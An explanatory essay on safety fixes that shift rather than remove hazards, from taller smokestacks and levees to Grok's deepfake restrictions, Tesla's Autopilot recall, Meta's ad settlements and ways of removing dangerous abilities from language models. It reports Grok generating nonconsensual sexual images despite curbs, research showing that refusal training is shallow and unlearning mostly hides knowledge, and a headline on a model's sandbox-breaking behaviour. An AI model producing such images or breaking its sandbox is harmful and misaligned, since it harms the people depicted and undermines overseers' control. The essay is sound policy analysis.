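Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, the US government limited how much sulphur dioxide the air could contain near the ground. A power station could comply by burning cleaner coal, or more cheaply by building a taller chimney so that the wind spread the gas over a wider area. The country had two chimneys over 500 feet tall in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985, according to Richard Revesz's *Federalism and Interstate Environmental Externalities* (1996). Power stations emitted about 17 million tons of sulphur dioxide in both 1970 and 1980. The gas had time to turn into acid high in the air, and the acid fell in rain on lakes and forests hundreds of miles away.

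In 1990 Congress capped power stations' total sulfur dioxide emissions, which had fallen to about 5 million tons a year by 2010. Taller chimneys didn't help stations meet the cap because they don't reduce total emissions. The 1970 Clean Air Act had still done a lot of good before the cap. The economists Kenneth Chay and Michael Greenstone estimated that its limits on soot and dust prevented about 1,300 infant deaths in 1972 alone.

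Levees, the banks that keep rivers and the sea off low land, can replace frequent small floods with rare large ones. They are usually public works, so they only loosely resemble an order to a company. Suppose a river floods 100 houses once every 10 years, an average of 10 houses a year. A levee reduces this to one flood a century, or an average of one house a year. People then feel safe enough to build there, and the town grows to 500 houses. The average rises to 5 houses a year, half of what it was before the levee, but each flood damages five times as many houses. If the town grows to 1,500 houses, the average rises to 15 a year, so the levee has increased the damage.

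Congress approved new levees for New Orleans after Hurricane Betsy flooded the city in 1965. Raymond Burby's *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy* (2006) reports that the government's engineers expected 79% of the project's benefits to come from new development that the levees would make possible. Hurricane Katrina overwhelmed the defences in 2005, and about a thousand people died in Louisiana. Many of them lived in neighbourhoods much older than the project, so new development behind the levees can't explain all of the deaths.

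From 1991, US rules required some water systems with high lead levels to replace the lead pipes between the street and homes. Utilities often owned only the part up to the property line, so they replaced that part and left the rest. Cutting an old pipe can shake lead particles loose, and joining new copper to old lead can speed up corrosion.

In 2011 scientific advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that replacing only part of a lead pipe often raised lead levels for days or months, and that nobody had shown it to reduce them reliably in that time. A study of Washington, DC, led by Mary Jean Brown and published the same year, found that children in homes with partly replaced pipes were about three times as likely to have high blood lead as children in homes without lead pipes. Partial replacement may have been no better for these children than leaving the pipe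 alone, though the utility could record each job as progress. In 2024 the EPA issued a rule requiring most water systems to replace the whole pipe, generally within ten years.

People often oversimplify the case of the *Eastland*, a Great Lakes passenger steamer. After the *Titanic* sank in 1912 with too few lifeboats, governments required ships to carry more. On 2 July 1915 the *Eastland*'s owners added three lifeboats and six rafts, which put extra weight high on the ship. On 24 July it rolled over beside its dock in Chicago with about 2,500 people on board, and 844 died.

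George Hilton's *Eastland: Legacy of the Titanic* (1995) makes the fullest case that adding lifeboats caused an already unstable ship to capsize. The *Eastland* had nearly capsized in 1904, long before the lifeboats were added, and it relied on tanks of water low in the hull to stay upright. In 1935 a federal appeals court blamed the engineer for failing to fill those tanks properly. The lifeboats therefore look like the last of several causes, and a stable ship could have carried them safely.

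It is also doubtful that the law caused the owners to add the lifeboats, because the new US lifeboat rules had not yet taken effect. The owners had another reason to add them, since the extra boats allowed the ship to carry 2,500 passengers instead of 2,183. At 65 kilograms each, 317 more people weigh about 20 tonnes, so the added passengers may have done as much harm as the boats. An AI company does something similar when it adds a filter and then offers its product to more users.

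| Fix | What people could see | Where the hazard went | Who noticed | How long it took | Did total harm still fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burying New York's wires | Streets clear of wires | Manholes and lamp posts | Newspapers; utilities only after Lane's death | Months for explosions, over a century for stray voltage | Very probably |
| Taller smokestacks | Cleaner air near the power station | Lakes and forests downwind | Ecologists | About 4 years, then 16 more to get a cap | Yes for the Act as a whole, but chimneys only spread the sulphur |
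| Levees | Dry land | Rarer, larger floods | Geographers, then flooded residents | 40 years in New Orleans | Depends on how much people build |
| Partial lead pipe replacement | New pipe in the street | Water from the old section | Engineers and health researchers | About 20 years | Probably not |
| Lifeboats on the *Eastland* | More lifeboats | The ship's balance | Everyone | 22 days | Not on that ship |

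Ecologists noticed acid rain quickly partly because they were already measuring rain in a New Hampshire forest for other reasons before the 1970 Act. Con Edison had no such measurements of stray voltage, so it could not have known whether the problem was growing or shrinking before 2004. A regulator who expects an order to move harm from one AI product to another would need to start measuring harm in the second product before issuing the order.

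### The cases that nobody remembers

Like Graham and Wiener's examples, these cases can't show how often an order moves its hazard. Nobody writes a book about a steamer that took on extra lifeboats and stayed upright. Suppose that governments issue 1,000 safety orders, of which 950 work and 50 backfire. If historians write about 40 of the failures and 10 of the successes, someone who reads all their books will see an 80% failure rate, when the true rate is 5%. (These numbers are invented.)

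New York also has a success from the same period. Freight trains ran at street level along Tenth and Eleventh Avenues and hit so many people that both streets became known as "Death Avenue". The railroad first tried to warn people by hiring men on horseback to ride ahead of the trains and wave flags, but this wasn't enough. One organisation estimated in 1910 that 548 people had been killed and 1,574 injured on Eleventh Avenue over the years.

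In 1929, after decades of public pressure and state legislation, New York City, the state and the railroad agreed to take the trains off the street. The railroad moved much of the line onto a viaduct, which opened in 1934 and is now partly a park called the High Line. The last street-level trains ran in 1941. After that, freight trains could no longer hit people crossing the street. Trucks, which also kill pedestrians, later took over much of the freight, but they were replacing trains across the country, including on lines that were under no such order.

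Both fixes moved a hazard away from people without removing it, since trains still ran above the avenue and current still ran beneath the streets. The viaduct worked better because its trains could not hit pedestrians. Buried wires could still shock people through a metal cover or lamp post, or injure them by igniting a pocket of gas.

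## What happened when regulators pressed for fixes to AI products

Outsiders have sometimes checked a fix to an AI product within days, whereas New York's utilities took more than a century to start looking for stray voltage. These checks can be quick because anyone with an account can send a chatbot the same request before and after the fix. But outsiders mostly see what users make public, and the companies hold the rest of the records.

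### Grok's restrictions, one access point at a time

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which people can use on Grok.com, in an app, or on X, Musk's social network. On X, a user can reply to a stranger's photograph, tag Grok's account and ask for an altered version, which Grok posts in the same thread. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, explain that this made abuse easy because one public message replaced the separate steps of finding a tool, uploading a photograph, making a fake sexual image in private and publishing it somewhere else.

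In late December 2025, huge numbers of users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs. Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, according to separate estimates by The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*). Several governments opened investigations, and X restricted the tool in stages.

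Most of the dates in the table come from *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics. Futurism reported that the web version stayed free after 9 January, and PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* covered the measures X announced in mid-January.

| Date in 2026 | What changed | Where it applied | What stayed available |
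|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Only paying users could make or edit images | Grok's account on X | The same pictures for anyone who paid; Grok.com for free |
| 12 January | Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok | Those two countries | Grok everywhere else |
| 15 January | X said it had stopped Grok's account from making intimate images of people, with some blocks only where local law bans such pictures | Grok's account on X | The separate Grok Imagine app |

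The paywall and the national blocks limited who could use the tool, while the 15 January measures filtered requests at one access point. AI Forensics found that paying users made 22% of Grok's images on X before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. It concluded that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability".

### How far abuse fell on X

AI Forensics collected 20,000 images that Grok posted on X between 25 December and 1 January, whatever their subject. Of these, 53% showed people wearing very little. On 13 and 14 January, that share was below 10%.

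The paywall alone can't explain such a drop in the share. Suppose Grok makes 1,000 images a day, 530 of them showing people in minimal attire, and non-paying users request 780 of the 1,000. If those users all leave, and paying users want the same kinds of picture as everyone else, Grok makes 220 images a day, about 117 of them showing people in minimal attire. The number of these images has fallen by 78%, but their share of the total is still 53%. For the share to fall below 10%, Grok must have refused many requests, or the remaining users must have asked for different pictures.

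AI Forensics thinks X had added some safeguards. If so, X probably began filtering before it announced its measures on 15 January, because AI Forensics had already taken the second sample by then. Bad publicity may also have discouraged some users.

"Minimal attire" is only a rough indicator of abuse. Some of the pictures may have shown invented people, or users who wanted pictures of themselves. Others may have humiliated someone without showing much skin. AI Forensics gives the example of an image that removes a Muslim woman's hijab.

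Fontana and colleagues measured abuse more directly, though only after the restrictions. They collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok on X between 19 February and 27 March 2026, and used an AI model and human reviewers to examine roughly 50,000 in which Grok had made an image. In about 3% of these, Grok had produced a sexualised image of a real person without their consent.

AI Forensics looked at clothing, while Fontana and colleagues counted abusive requests that Grok had carried out, so the three figures (53%, 10% and 3%) can't be read as a steady decline. The 3% still amounts to about 1,500 conversations in 37 days, or 40 a day, in a sample that covers only part of what Grok posted. The abuse continued throughout the period, and nearly a quarter of the targets were private individuals. The researchers couldn't retrieve the images from another 1,436 conversations, possibly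 because users or X had deleted them, so the sample may leave out some of the worst cases.

Even so, the fall on X looks real. Researchers who spoke to WIRED in June thought filters added since January had reduced "undressing" images of real people, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Users of deepfake forums, who had no reason to make xAI look good, were complaining about tighter moderation.

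The filters may not have protected men as well as women. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reported that Grok still undressed men in photographs, a gap that a regulator could easily miss by testing only with photographs of women. Most victims were women, so the gap accounts for a small share of the harm, but the fix would not have helped a man whose picture someone altered.

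### What stayed on Grok's own site

WIRED and AI Forensics reported on 7 January that Grok.com was producing far more explicit material, including full nudity and sexual acts, than Grok's account on X. xAI had offered a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok.com since August 2025. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok, and most of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Some of it depicted politicians, and some depicted people who appeared to be minors. On 20 January, five days after X announced its measures, Grok could still make sexualised images of people.

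Reports of abusive material on Grok.com came out two days before X's first restriction, so they don't prove that the abuse moved there from X, as is often claimed. Some users may have switched to the website afterwards. Comparing the number of abusive requests on Grok.com before and after 9 January would be the way to find out, but only xAI has the records to do that.

After X announced its measures, Reuters tested Grok itself. *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* describes how nine reporters asked for sexualised images of people, sometimes warning Grok that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) in a later one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

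These results are compatible with the large fall on X. AI Forensics measured what Grok's account posted publicly, while the reporters measured how often Grok complied when asked directly for what it was supposed to refuse. The companies could have stopped most of the public abuse and still left a chatbot that usually complied. X's announcement concerned only Grok's public output, so anyone who took it to cover the whole product would have been badly misled.

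In June, WIRED looked through hundreds of public Grok.com links and found dozens of sexualised images and videos of real women, including a member of the US Congress. IBTimes UK reports that the site keeps images private by default and hides when they were made, so WIRED's count can't show how much abuse there was on Grok.com or whether it was rising or falling. The material disappeared from the site after WIRED asked about it. xAI and X did not reply. Removing a few dozen links is a very small fix if most of what users make is private.

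xAI told Canada's privacy commissioner that it had stopped users from altering the clothing in photographs and had added checks for abusive images on social media. The commissioner, who had the power to ask for better evidence, found that the companies had not "demonstrated the effectiveness of these safeguards". The safeguards may have worked, but xAI was best placed to show that they did and hadn't done so.

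### Whether users moved to other tools

People who wanted such images could get them from many other websites. ISD's *Mapping the ’Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) identified 181 websites that turn photographs of real people into nude images or videos. Together they had more than 40 million unique visitors a month, and the largest had 9 million. On 1 April 2026, people in the UK could reach 163 of the sites, and only two of those checked that visitors were adults.

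None of this shows that Grok's users went to these sites. ISD counted the sites and their visitors, but neither ISD nor Fontana and colleagues, AI Forensics or Reuters traced people who had stopped using Grok. A researcher could compare monthly visits to the 181 sites before and after X's restrictions and look for a jump beyond the existing growth. Even a clear jump would be hard to interpret, because millions of people had also learned that such tools exist from weeks of news coverage about Grok.

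Cuevas and Ribeiro, whom Fontana and colleagues cite, studied three forums where people make sexual images of others without consent, and found that a new US law had not suppressed activity there. Members of such forums are probably among the most determined users, so the result is weaker evidence about people who joined in on X because everyone else was doing it. The crime reviews suggest that many of those people would stop.

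If users did move to separate websites, the harm would also be different, because they would have to publish the images themselves and many wouldn't. A woman on X would no longer see an altered picture of herself directly beneath her own post, with a crowd of strangers asking for more. But a picture made privately and sent to classmates can be just as damaging, and is much harder for researchers to count.

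### Why regulators reached X first

Regulators had more power over X than over Grok.com. Ofcom (2026), the UK's communications regulator, explained in February that the Online Safety Act covers services where users share material with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. It could investigate the spread of illegal images on X, but not their creation on the standalone Grok service. The EU had a similar gap. AI Forensics points out that the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates large platforms, applied to X but not to Grok's website and apps, so pressure on X could leave the same abilities available there.

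The restrictions followed these legal boundaries quite closely. But X was also where the public could see the images, so it is unclear from the pattern whether the company was reacting to regulators or to bad publicity.

The DSA should have caught the problem earlier, because it requires the largest platforms to assess their own risks every year. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026), the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle reports that X had produced three of these annual reports and that none assessed Grok, although it was part of the platform. AI Forensics notes that X did name generative AI in general as a serious source of risk. X also classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The usual weakness of management rules is that they let a company decide what its assessment will cover.

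Neither of the main investigations has produced a ruling on Grok. The European Commission opened one on 26 January to find out whether X had properly assessed Grok's risks and sent the Commission a report before adding Grok to the platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle was still waiting for the outcome on 3 December.

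Ofcom opened its investigation on 12 January and, according to Digital Policy Alert, planned to test X and Grok with its own accounts in February and March. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that Ofcom narrowed the case on 14 October to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had also discovered that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age. The fault had little to do with Grok, and X corrected it at once, so Ofcom set that part of the case aside without making a finding. Children in the UK benefited quickly, but there is no official judgment on whether X had broken the rules or how long the fault had lasted.

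The EU's ban on nudification tools, in force since 2 December, closes part of the gap because it applies to AI systems wherever people use them, including on Grok.com. The part that protects adults, as quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), covers realistic images of a person's "intimate parts" or of a person engaged in sexually explicit activities. Many of the pictures that caused the scandal in January showed women in bikinis, so the ban may not cover them.

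NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU on the afternoon the ban took effect. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation made the count for Green members of the European Parliament. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over six million from the EU. The one site that had apparently closed was governed by Estonian law.

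It is too soon to judge a ban after one afternoon, especially when fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The October figures are useful mainly as a baseline, and only if someone also counts visits to smaller sites. The Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such tools from spreading, which could make it harder for new sites to find users.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

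A recall can also reach nearly every product it covers without anyone knowing whether the fix works. Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle in front, but the driver is supposed to watch the road and be ready to take over. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, began investigating Autopilot in 2021, after 11 reports of Teslas hitting parked emergency vehicles. The agency eventually found 467 crashes involving Autopilot, with 54 injuries and 14 deaths (Krisher, 2024, *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes*).

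When Tesla agreed to a recall over Autopilot in December 2023, it described the defect as controls that "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse" (quoted in NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). A regulator could instead have described the hazard as a system that steers well enough for drivers to stop paying attention, on roads it was never designed for. Tesla's description led naturally to a fix that added controls and warnings but left Autopilot available on those roads.

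Tesla sent the fix to its cars as a software update. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* lists the main parts:

- The car displays larger warnings on some models, closer to the driver's line of sight.
- It checks more strictly that the driver is paying attention just after Autopilot comes on, and on roads other than highways.
- Drivers can turn Autopilot on with a single pull of the lever, which should make it clearer whether it is on.
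- The car slows down more noticeably if the driver overrides the steering by accident.
- Drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention lose Autopilot for a week.

NHTSA noted that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and let drivers easily reverse it. Krisher reports that the parts drivers had to switch on included the more noticeable slowdown, and that investigators asked Tesla how many drivers had done so. The drivers who most need such a feature are probably the least likely to look for it.

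NHTSA opened a new inquiry, RQ24009, on 25 April 2024 to find out whether Tesla's Autopilot update was an adequate remedy. By then it knew of 20 crashes involving cars that already had the update. In nine, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. In five, the driver had overridden Autopilot by accident, a problem the update was meant to address.

Twenty crashes in about four months, among 2 million cars, prove that the update didn't eliminate the hazard. To find out whether the update reduced it, NHTSA would need to compare crashes per million miles driven with Autopilot on before and after the update. The 467 earlier crashes are a poor baseline because they built up over several years while the number of Teslas was growing. Tesla also released further safety updates outside the recall, including one for crashes on wet roads, so the original remedy might have contributed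 little to any later fall in crashes.

The agency's own test gave a clearer result. Its investigators covered the cabin camera that watches the driver and compared cars with and without the update. They were "unable to identify a difference" in when the car began its series of warnings. Drivers whose camera had a clear view may still have got earlier or better warnings, a possibility missed by accounts that left out the covered camera and implied the update had changed nothing. But a safeguard against inattentive drivers should also work when the camera can't see them, and there the test found no improvement over the old software.

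Phil Koopman, a specialist in automated driving, told Krisher that Tesla had tried "to do the least possible remedy". Missy Cummings, an engineering professor, doubted that any monitoring could solve the problem, because a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. Her doubt fits the older experiments with cruise control, in which even drivers who knew the system's limits were slow to take over.

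NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 Tesla cars, or 98.8%, as remedied by January 2026. The share had already reached 90% in Tesla's first report, filed on 1 May 2024, six days after NHTSA began to ask whether the remedy worked.

The count shows how many cars received the software, including any whose owners didn't switch on the optional parts. For a faulty airbag, such a count is a fair measure of safety because replacing the part removes the defect. But when a fix is meant to change how people behave, almost every car can receive it while drivers drive as they did before.

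### A Tesla inquiry that ended with fewer reports

NHTSA had better evidence when it closed another Tesla case in July 2026. In 2022 it began investigating unexpected braking in about 695,000 cars, and Tesla released software updates early that year to address it. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) lists 300 reports when the inquiry opened, 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

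Here the agency had evidence from the road. The figures aren't perfect, because the 300 reports built up before the inquiry and don't cover a single calendar year like the later totals. Some owners may also have got used to the fault or given up reporting it, but it is hard to believe that this alone reduced the reports to three. NHTSA also judged the hazard to be low in the first place, because the cars had stayed in their lanes and hadn't slowed enough to cause a collision with the vehicle behind.

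Owner complaints are much better at revealing unexpected braking than inattention. Drivers notice immediately and are annoyed when their car brakes for no reason, but a driver who has stopped watching the road notices nothing until a crash, and may not blame the software even then. If NHTSA had judged the Autopilot remedy by owner complaints, it might have closed that case too.

### Meta's two settlements over housing advertisements

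Meta, which owns Facebook, has changed the same kind of advertising tool twice under legal pressure, once by removing information from it and once by promising a result that would be measured.

Civil rights groups had sued Facebook for letting advertisers hide housing, job and credit advertisements from people of a particular race, sex or age. In a settlement in March 2019, the company agreed to stop advertisers from choosing audiences for these advertisements by age, sex or postcode. It also agreed to change Lookalike Audiences, a tool that took an advertiser's list of existing customers and found other users who resembled them. The replacement, Special Ad Audiences, did the same but ignored sensitive details such as age and sex.

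For a while, Facebook offered both the old and new tools, so outsiders could compare them. In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues gave both tools the same lists of people, such as one made up largely of women, and measured who was in the resulting audiences. The new tool's audiences were almost as skewed by sex and age as the old tool's, and the researchers found skew by race as well.

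Facebook knows which pages people like and what they click on, and men and women differ on average in both. An algorithm that looks for people who behave like the women on a list will therefore find mostly women, even without data on anyone's sex. The discrimination continued even though Facebook had removed the sensitive inputs as promised.

The 2019 settlement also did not change the algorithm that decides which members of an audience see an advertisement. Muhammad Ali and colleagues showed in *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019) that this algorithm could skew who sees an advertisement by itself. They bought job advertisements aimed at the same broad audience, and Facebook showed those for lumber work to an audience that was about 90% male and those for supermarket cashiers to one that was about 85% female.

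The US Justice Department's June 2022 settlement with Meta dealt with both problems. Meta paid the maximum legal penalty of $115,054, a trivial sum for the company. It also agreed to retire Special Ad Audiences and to build a new system for housing advertisements. The system compares the people who see an advertisement with everyone who was eligible to see it, then adjusts who sees it next.

In January 2023 the two sides agreed on limits for how much the people who saw an advertisement could differ from the users eligible to see it. By the end of that year, the difference had to be no more than 10% by sex in 91.7% of the advertisements covered, and no more than 10% by estimated race or ethnicity in 81.0% of them. For example, if half of the eligible users are women and women account for 58% of the views, the difference is 8 percentage points and the advertisement is within the limit. If women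 account for 65%, the difference is 15 points and the advertisement exceeds it. An outside firm, Guidehouse, would check the results, and a court would oversee the agreement until June 2026.

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Basileal Imana and colleagues tested the new system by buying advertisements as any customer could. They found that it reduced the differences between groups. This improvement on 2019 was possible largely because the settlement named a measurable result.

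Imana and colleagues also found weaknesses in the settlement's targets, which count views rather than people. If 500 men see a housing advertisement once and 250 women see it twice, each group has 500 views and the measured difference is zero, though twice as many men have seen it. Meta could also meet the targets by showing an advertisement to fewer men, without showing it to any more women. In the researchers' tests, Meta's system made it more expensive to reach each person, so advertisers with fixed budgets reached fewer people and some users missed advertisements they would otherwise have seen. Another method the researchers tried reduced the differences at a lower cost, so the extra expense was avoidable.

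The settlement may also have improved the delivery of job and credit advertisements. The Justice Department's case concerned only housing, but Meta said in 2022 that it would use the new system for those advertisements too. It did not do the same for college advertisements, and in 2024 Imana and two colleagues reported racial skew in how Meta delivered them. There is no reason to think the settlement shifted skew from housing to college advertisements. Meta had fixed only the kinds of advertisement that people had sued or complained about.

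### Companion chatbots and teenagers

Companion chatbots play the part of a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Several families have sued the makers after teenagers died or harmed themselves, and two US states have passed laws about these chatbots.

New York's law took effect in November 2025. A company that offers an AI companion must have a way to detect when a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and must refer that user to a crisis service. It must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

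California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, imposes similar duties on suicide and self-harm and adds others for minors. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from showing minors sexually explicit images or encouraging them to engage in sexual conduct. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

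Most of these duties belong near the bottom of the hierarchy of controls because they add reminders and referrals without changing the companion itself. A teenager who spends two hours each evening on one app and two on another might never see a three-hour reminder. California's extra protections for children apply only when the company knows a user's age, so a company that avoids finding out has fewer duties.

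From July 2027, the law requires companies to tell California each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, but the numbers may be hard to interpret. If a company reports 10,000 referrals one year and 6,000 the next, its users may have been in less distress, or its software may have become worse at recognising distress. Regulators would need to check a sample of conversations to know which.

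Character.AI, one of the best-known companies in the field, went much further than either law required. In October 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. It was facing lawsuits at the time, including one from the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide. The company first limited minors' chats to two hours a day, then removed them by 25 November and offered teenagers other features, such as interactive stories. It also introduced new age checks. The company said fewer than a tenth of its users were minors.

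This removed the hazard for teenagers who stayed on the service as minors, instead of adding a warning to it. The companions still exist and adults can still talk to them, so the fix depends heavily on whether the age checks work. A 15-year-old who passes as an adult would disappear from the company's figures for minors while having the same conversations as before, without the extra protections for children. That would hide the hazard, even if Character.AI had tried hard to prevent it.

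Others could move to different products. The Pew Research Center surveyed US teenagers in September and October 2025, just before the announcement, and found that 9% used Character.AI and 59% used ChatGPT. Many of Character.AI's teenage users therefore probably already had access to another chatbot. Some of those products may be safer for them and others worse, and a few teenagers may have been upset to lose a companion they had talked to every day.

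Pew's survey gives researchers a baseline, but a second survey of different teenagers would show only whether each product had become more or less popular. To learn where Character.AI's users went, researchers would have to ask the same teenagers before and after the change which products they used, for how long and what they talked about. The last question matters most because it would distinguish teenagers who replaced a companion by asking ChatGPT to play the same character from those who ask it for help with homework.

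## Whether safety training removes a hazard from a model

X's restrictions on Grok left other access points open. Changing the model itself would apply at every access point, but it might only hide the dangerous ability.

A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights. The developer sets them by training the model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. The trained weights hold a great deal of knowledge, some of it dangerous, but nobody can find a fact in them and delete it like a file. A company that wants to change what the model does has four main options.

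| Fix | What the company does | Does it delete the ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Trains the finished model to decline certain requests | Usually not |
| Unlearning | Trains the finished model to do badly on selected topics | Mostly not, in the tests so far |
| Filter | Checks requests and answers with a separate program | No |
| Data filtering | Removes dangerous material before training starts | The model never gains some kinds of knowledge, but may still pick up bad tendencies |

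### Refusal training

In refusal training, a company trains the model on harmful requests paired with suitable refusals, or rates the model's own answers and adjusts its weights to make the higher-rated ones more likely. This teaches the model to decline, but it does not require the model to lose the ability to give the harmful answer.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed how little this training could change a model. They gave 330 harmful requests to two small models, each with and without safety training. Meta's Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests without the training and to none with it. The safety-trained version began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

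The researchers then made the version without safety training start its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", and its rate of harmful answers fell to 2.1%. For Google's Gemma-7B, the same opening cut the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had apparently learned from ordinary text that someone who starts by declining seldom goes on to help, so a few opening words could reduce harmful answers nearly as much as safety training.

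Qi and colleagues also compared the models' predictions at each point in a harmful answer before and after safety training. The training had changed the predictions a lot for the first few words and much less after that, which suggests that the models could still produce the rest of the answer. This helps explain why a little further training could undo the protection, sometimes even when the new training data was harmless.

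Those models are old, and developers have found ways to make refusals go deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a new training schedule on three models. The schedule suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as a standard method, and the advantage held well into the answer, which should make the refusals harder to undo. But the experiment measured how unlikely the models were to write unsafe text, and they may still be able to write it.

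### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself. Typically, a company collects examples of what the model should forget and what it should keep, then adjusts the weights until the model does badly on the first set and still does well on the second. Some methods leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model is answering. These preserve the model's other abilities but may leave the unwanted knowledge intact, according to *K-Bench* (2026), a comparison of thirteen methods.

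Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether changing the weights works any better. They started from a strict definition of removal. Take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the fact, the weights should contain no trace of which year is right. In mathematical terms:

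I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the right answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is the amount of information one gives about the other.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger used an indirect test. They made Llama 3 8B, another small Meta model, unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century. They then retrained it on four-fifths of those facts (628 questions) and tested it on the other 157. Learning the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of an unrelated one, so any large improvement on the 157 had to come from knowledge that was still in the weights. They summed up the result as a ratio:

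Recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

In an invented example, the original model scores 75% and the unlearned model climbs back to 69%, so the recovery rate is 92%. For facts from the model's original training, the actual rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods. Guessing among four options would score 25%, a recovery rate of 33% in this example, so the scale doesn't start at zero. Even so, 88% means that most of the "unlearned" knowledge was only hidden.

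Unlearning looked much better on facts that the researchers had recently added. They taught the model invented birthdays and then had it unlearn them, and with two of the three methods the recovery rate was below 35%. They suspect that brief extra training changes a model only superficially, so its effects are easier to reverse. A company that demonstrates unlearning on facts it has just taught the model could therefore honestly report a result that is far too optimistic.

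The test works for separate facts but not for a skill such as writing code, where practicing one part improves the rest. Even if retraining fails to bring the facts back, they may still be in the weights, hidden in a way that this kind of retraining doesn't undo.

### Filters around an unchanged model

A filter doesn't change a model's weights. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one model offered under two names. Claude Fable is available to anyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos is for vetted organisations whose legitimate work those safeguards would block.

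The hazard therefore remains, as the company acknowledges. In its *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The protection consists of the filters and the vetting.

It can be hard to tell from a filter's block rate whether the filter is getting better. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, while Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before. Both can be true, because the filters on Fable 5.1 also blocked some harmless requests and the new ones may make fewer such mistakes. But a weaker filter would also block fewer requests. To tell which happened, someone would have to check how many harmful requests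 got through each version.

### Leaving the material out

The best evidence of an ability that is truly missing comes from models that never had it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch and varied what they left out of the training data. A program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology. The strictest version dropped every flagged document, which removed roughly one in twelve of all documents. A less strict version used a second program to keep some of the harmless ones. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

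To see what the models had learned, the researchers asked them about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Originally, always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the test, where random guessing should score 25%. To fix this, the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version of the test that didn't show the options together.

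On that second version, the filtered models did no better than chance, but on unrelated subjects they did about as well as the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid a leading safeguard that developers add after training, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge. This is what we should expect if they would have to learn the material for the first time.

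Models trained on filtered data could still use the relevant passage when the researchers included it with the question. A safeguard added after training helped, but nothing they tried held up when someone both supplied the passage and retrained the model. A filtered model that can search the web might also find the missing information, though the person using it could often have searched for it too.

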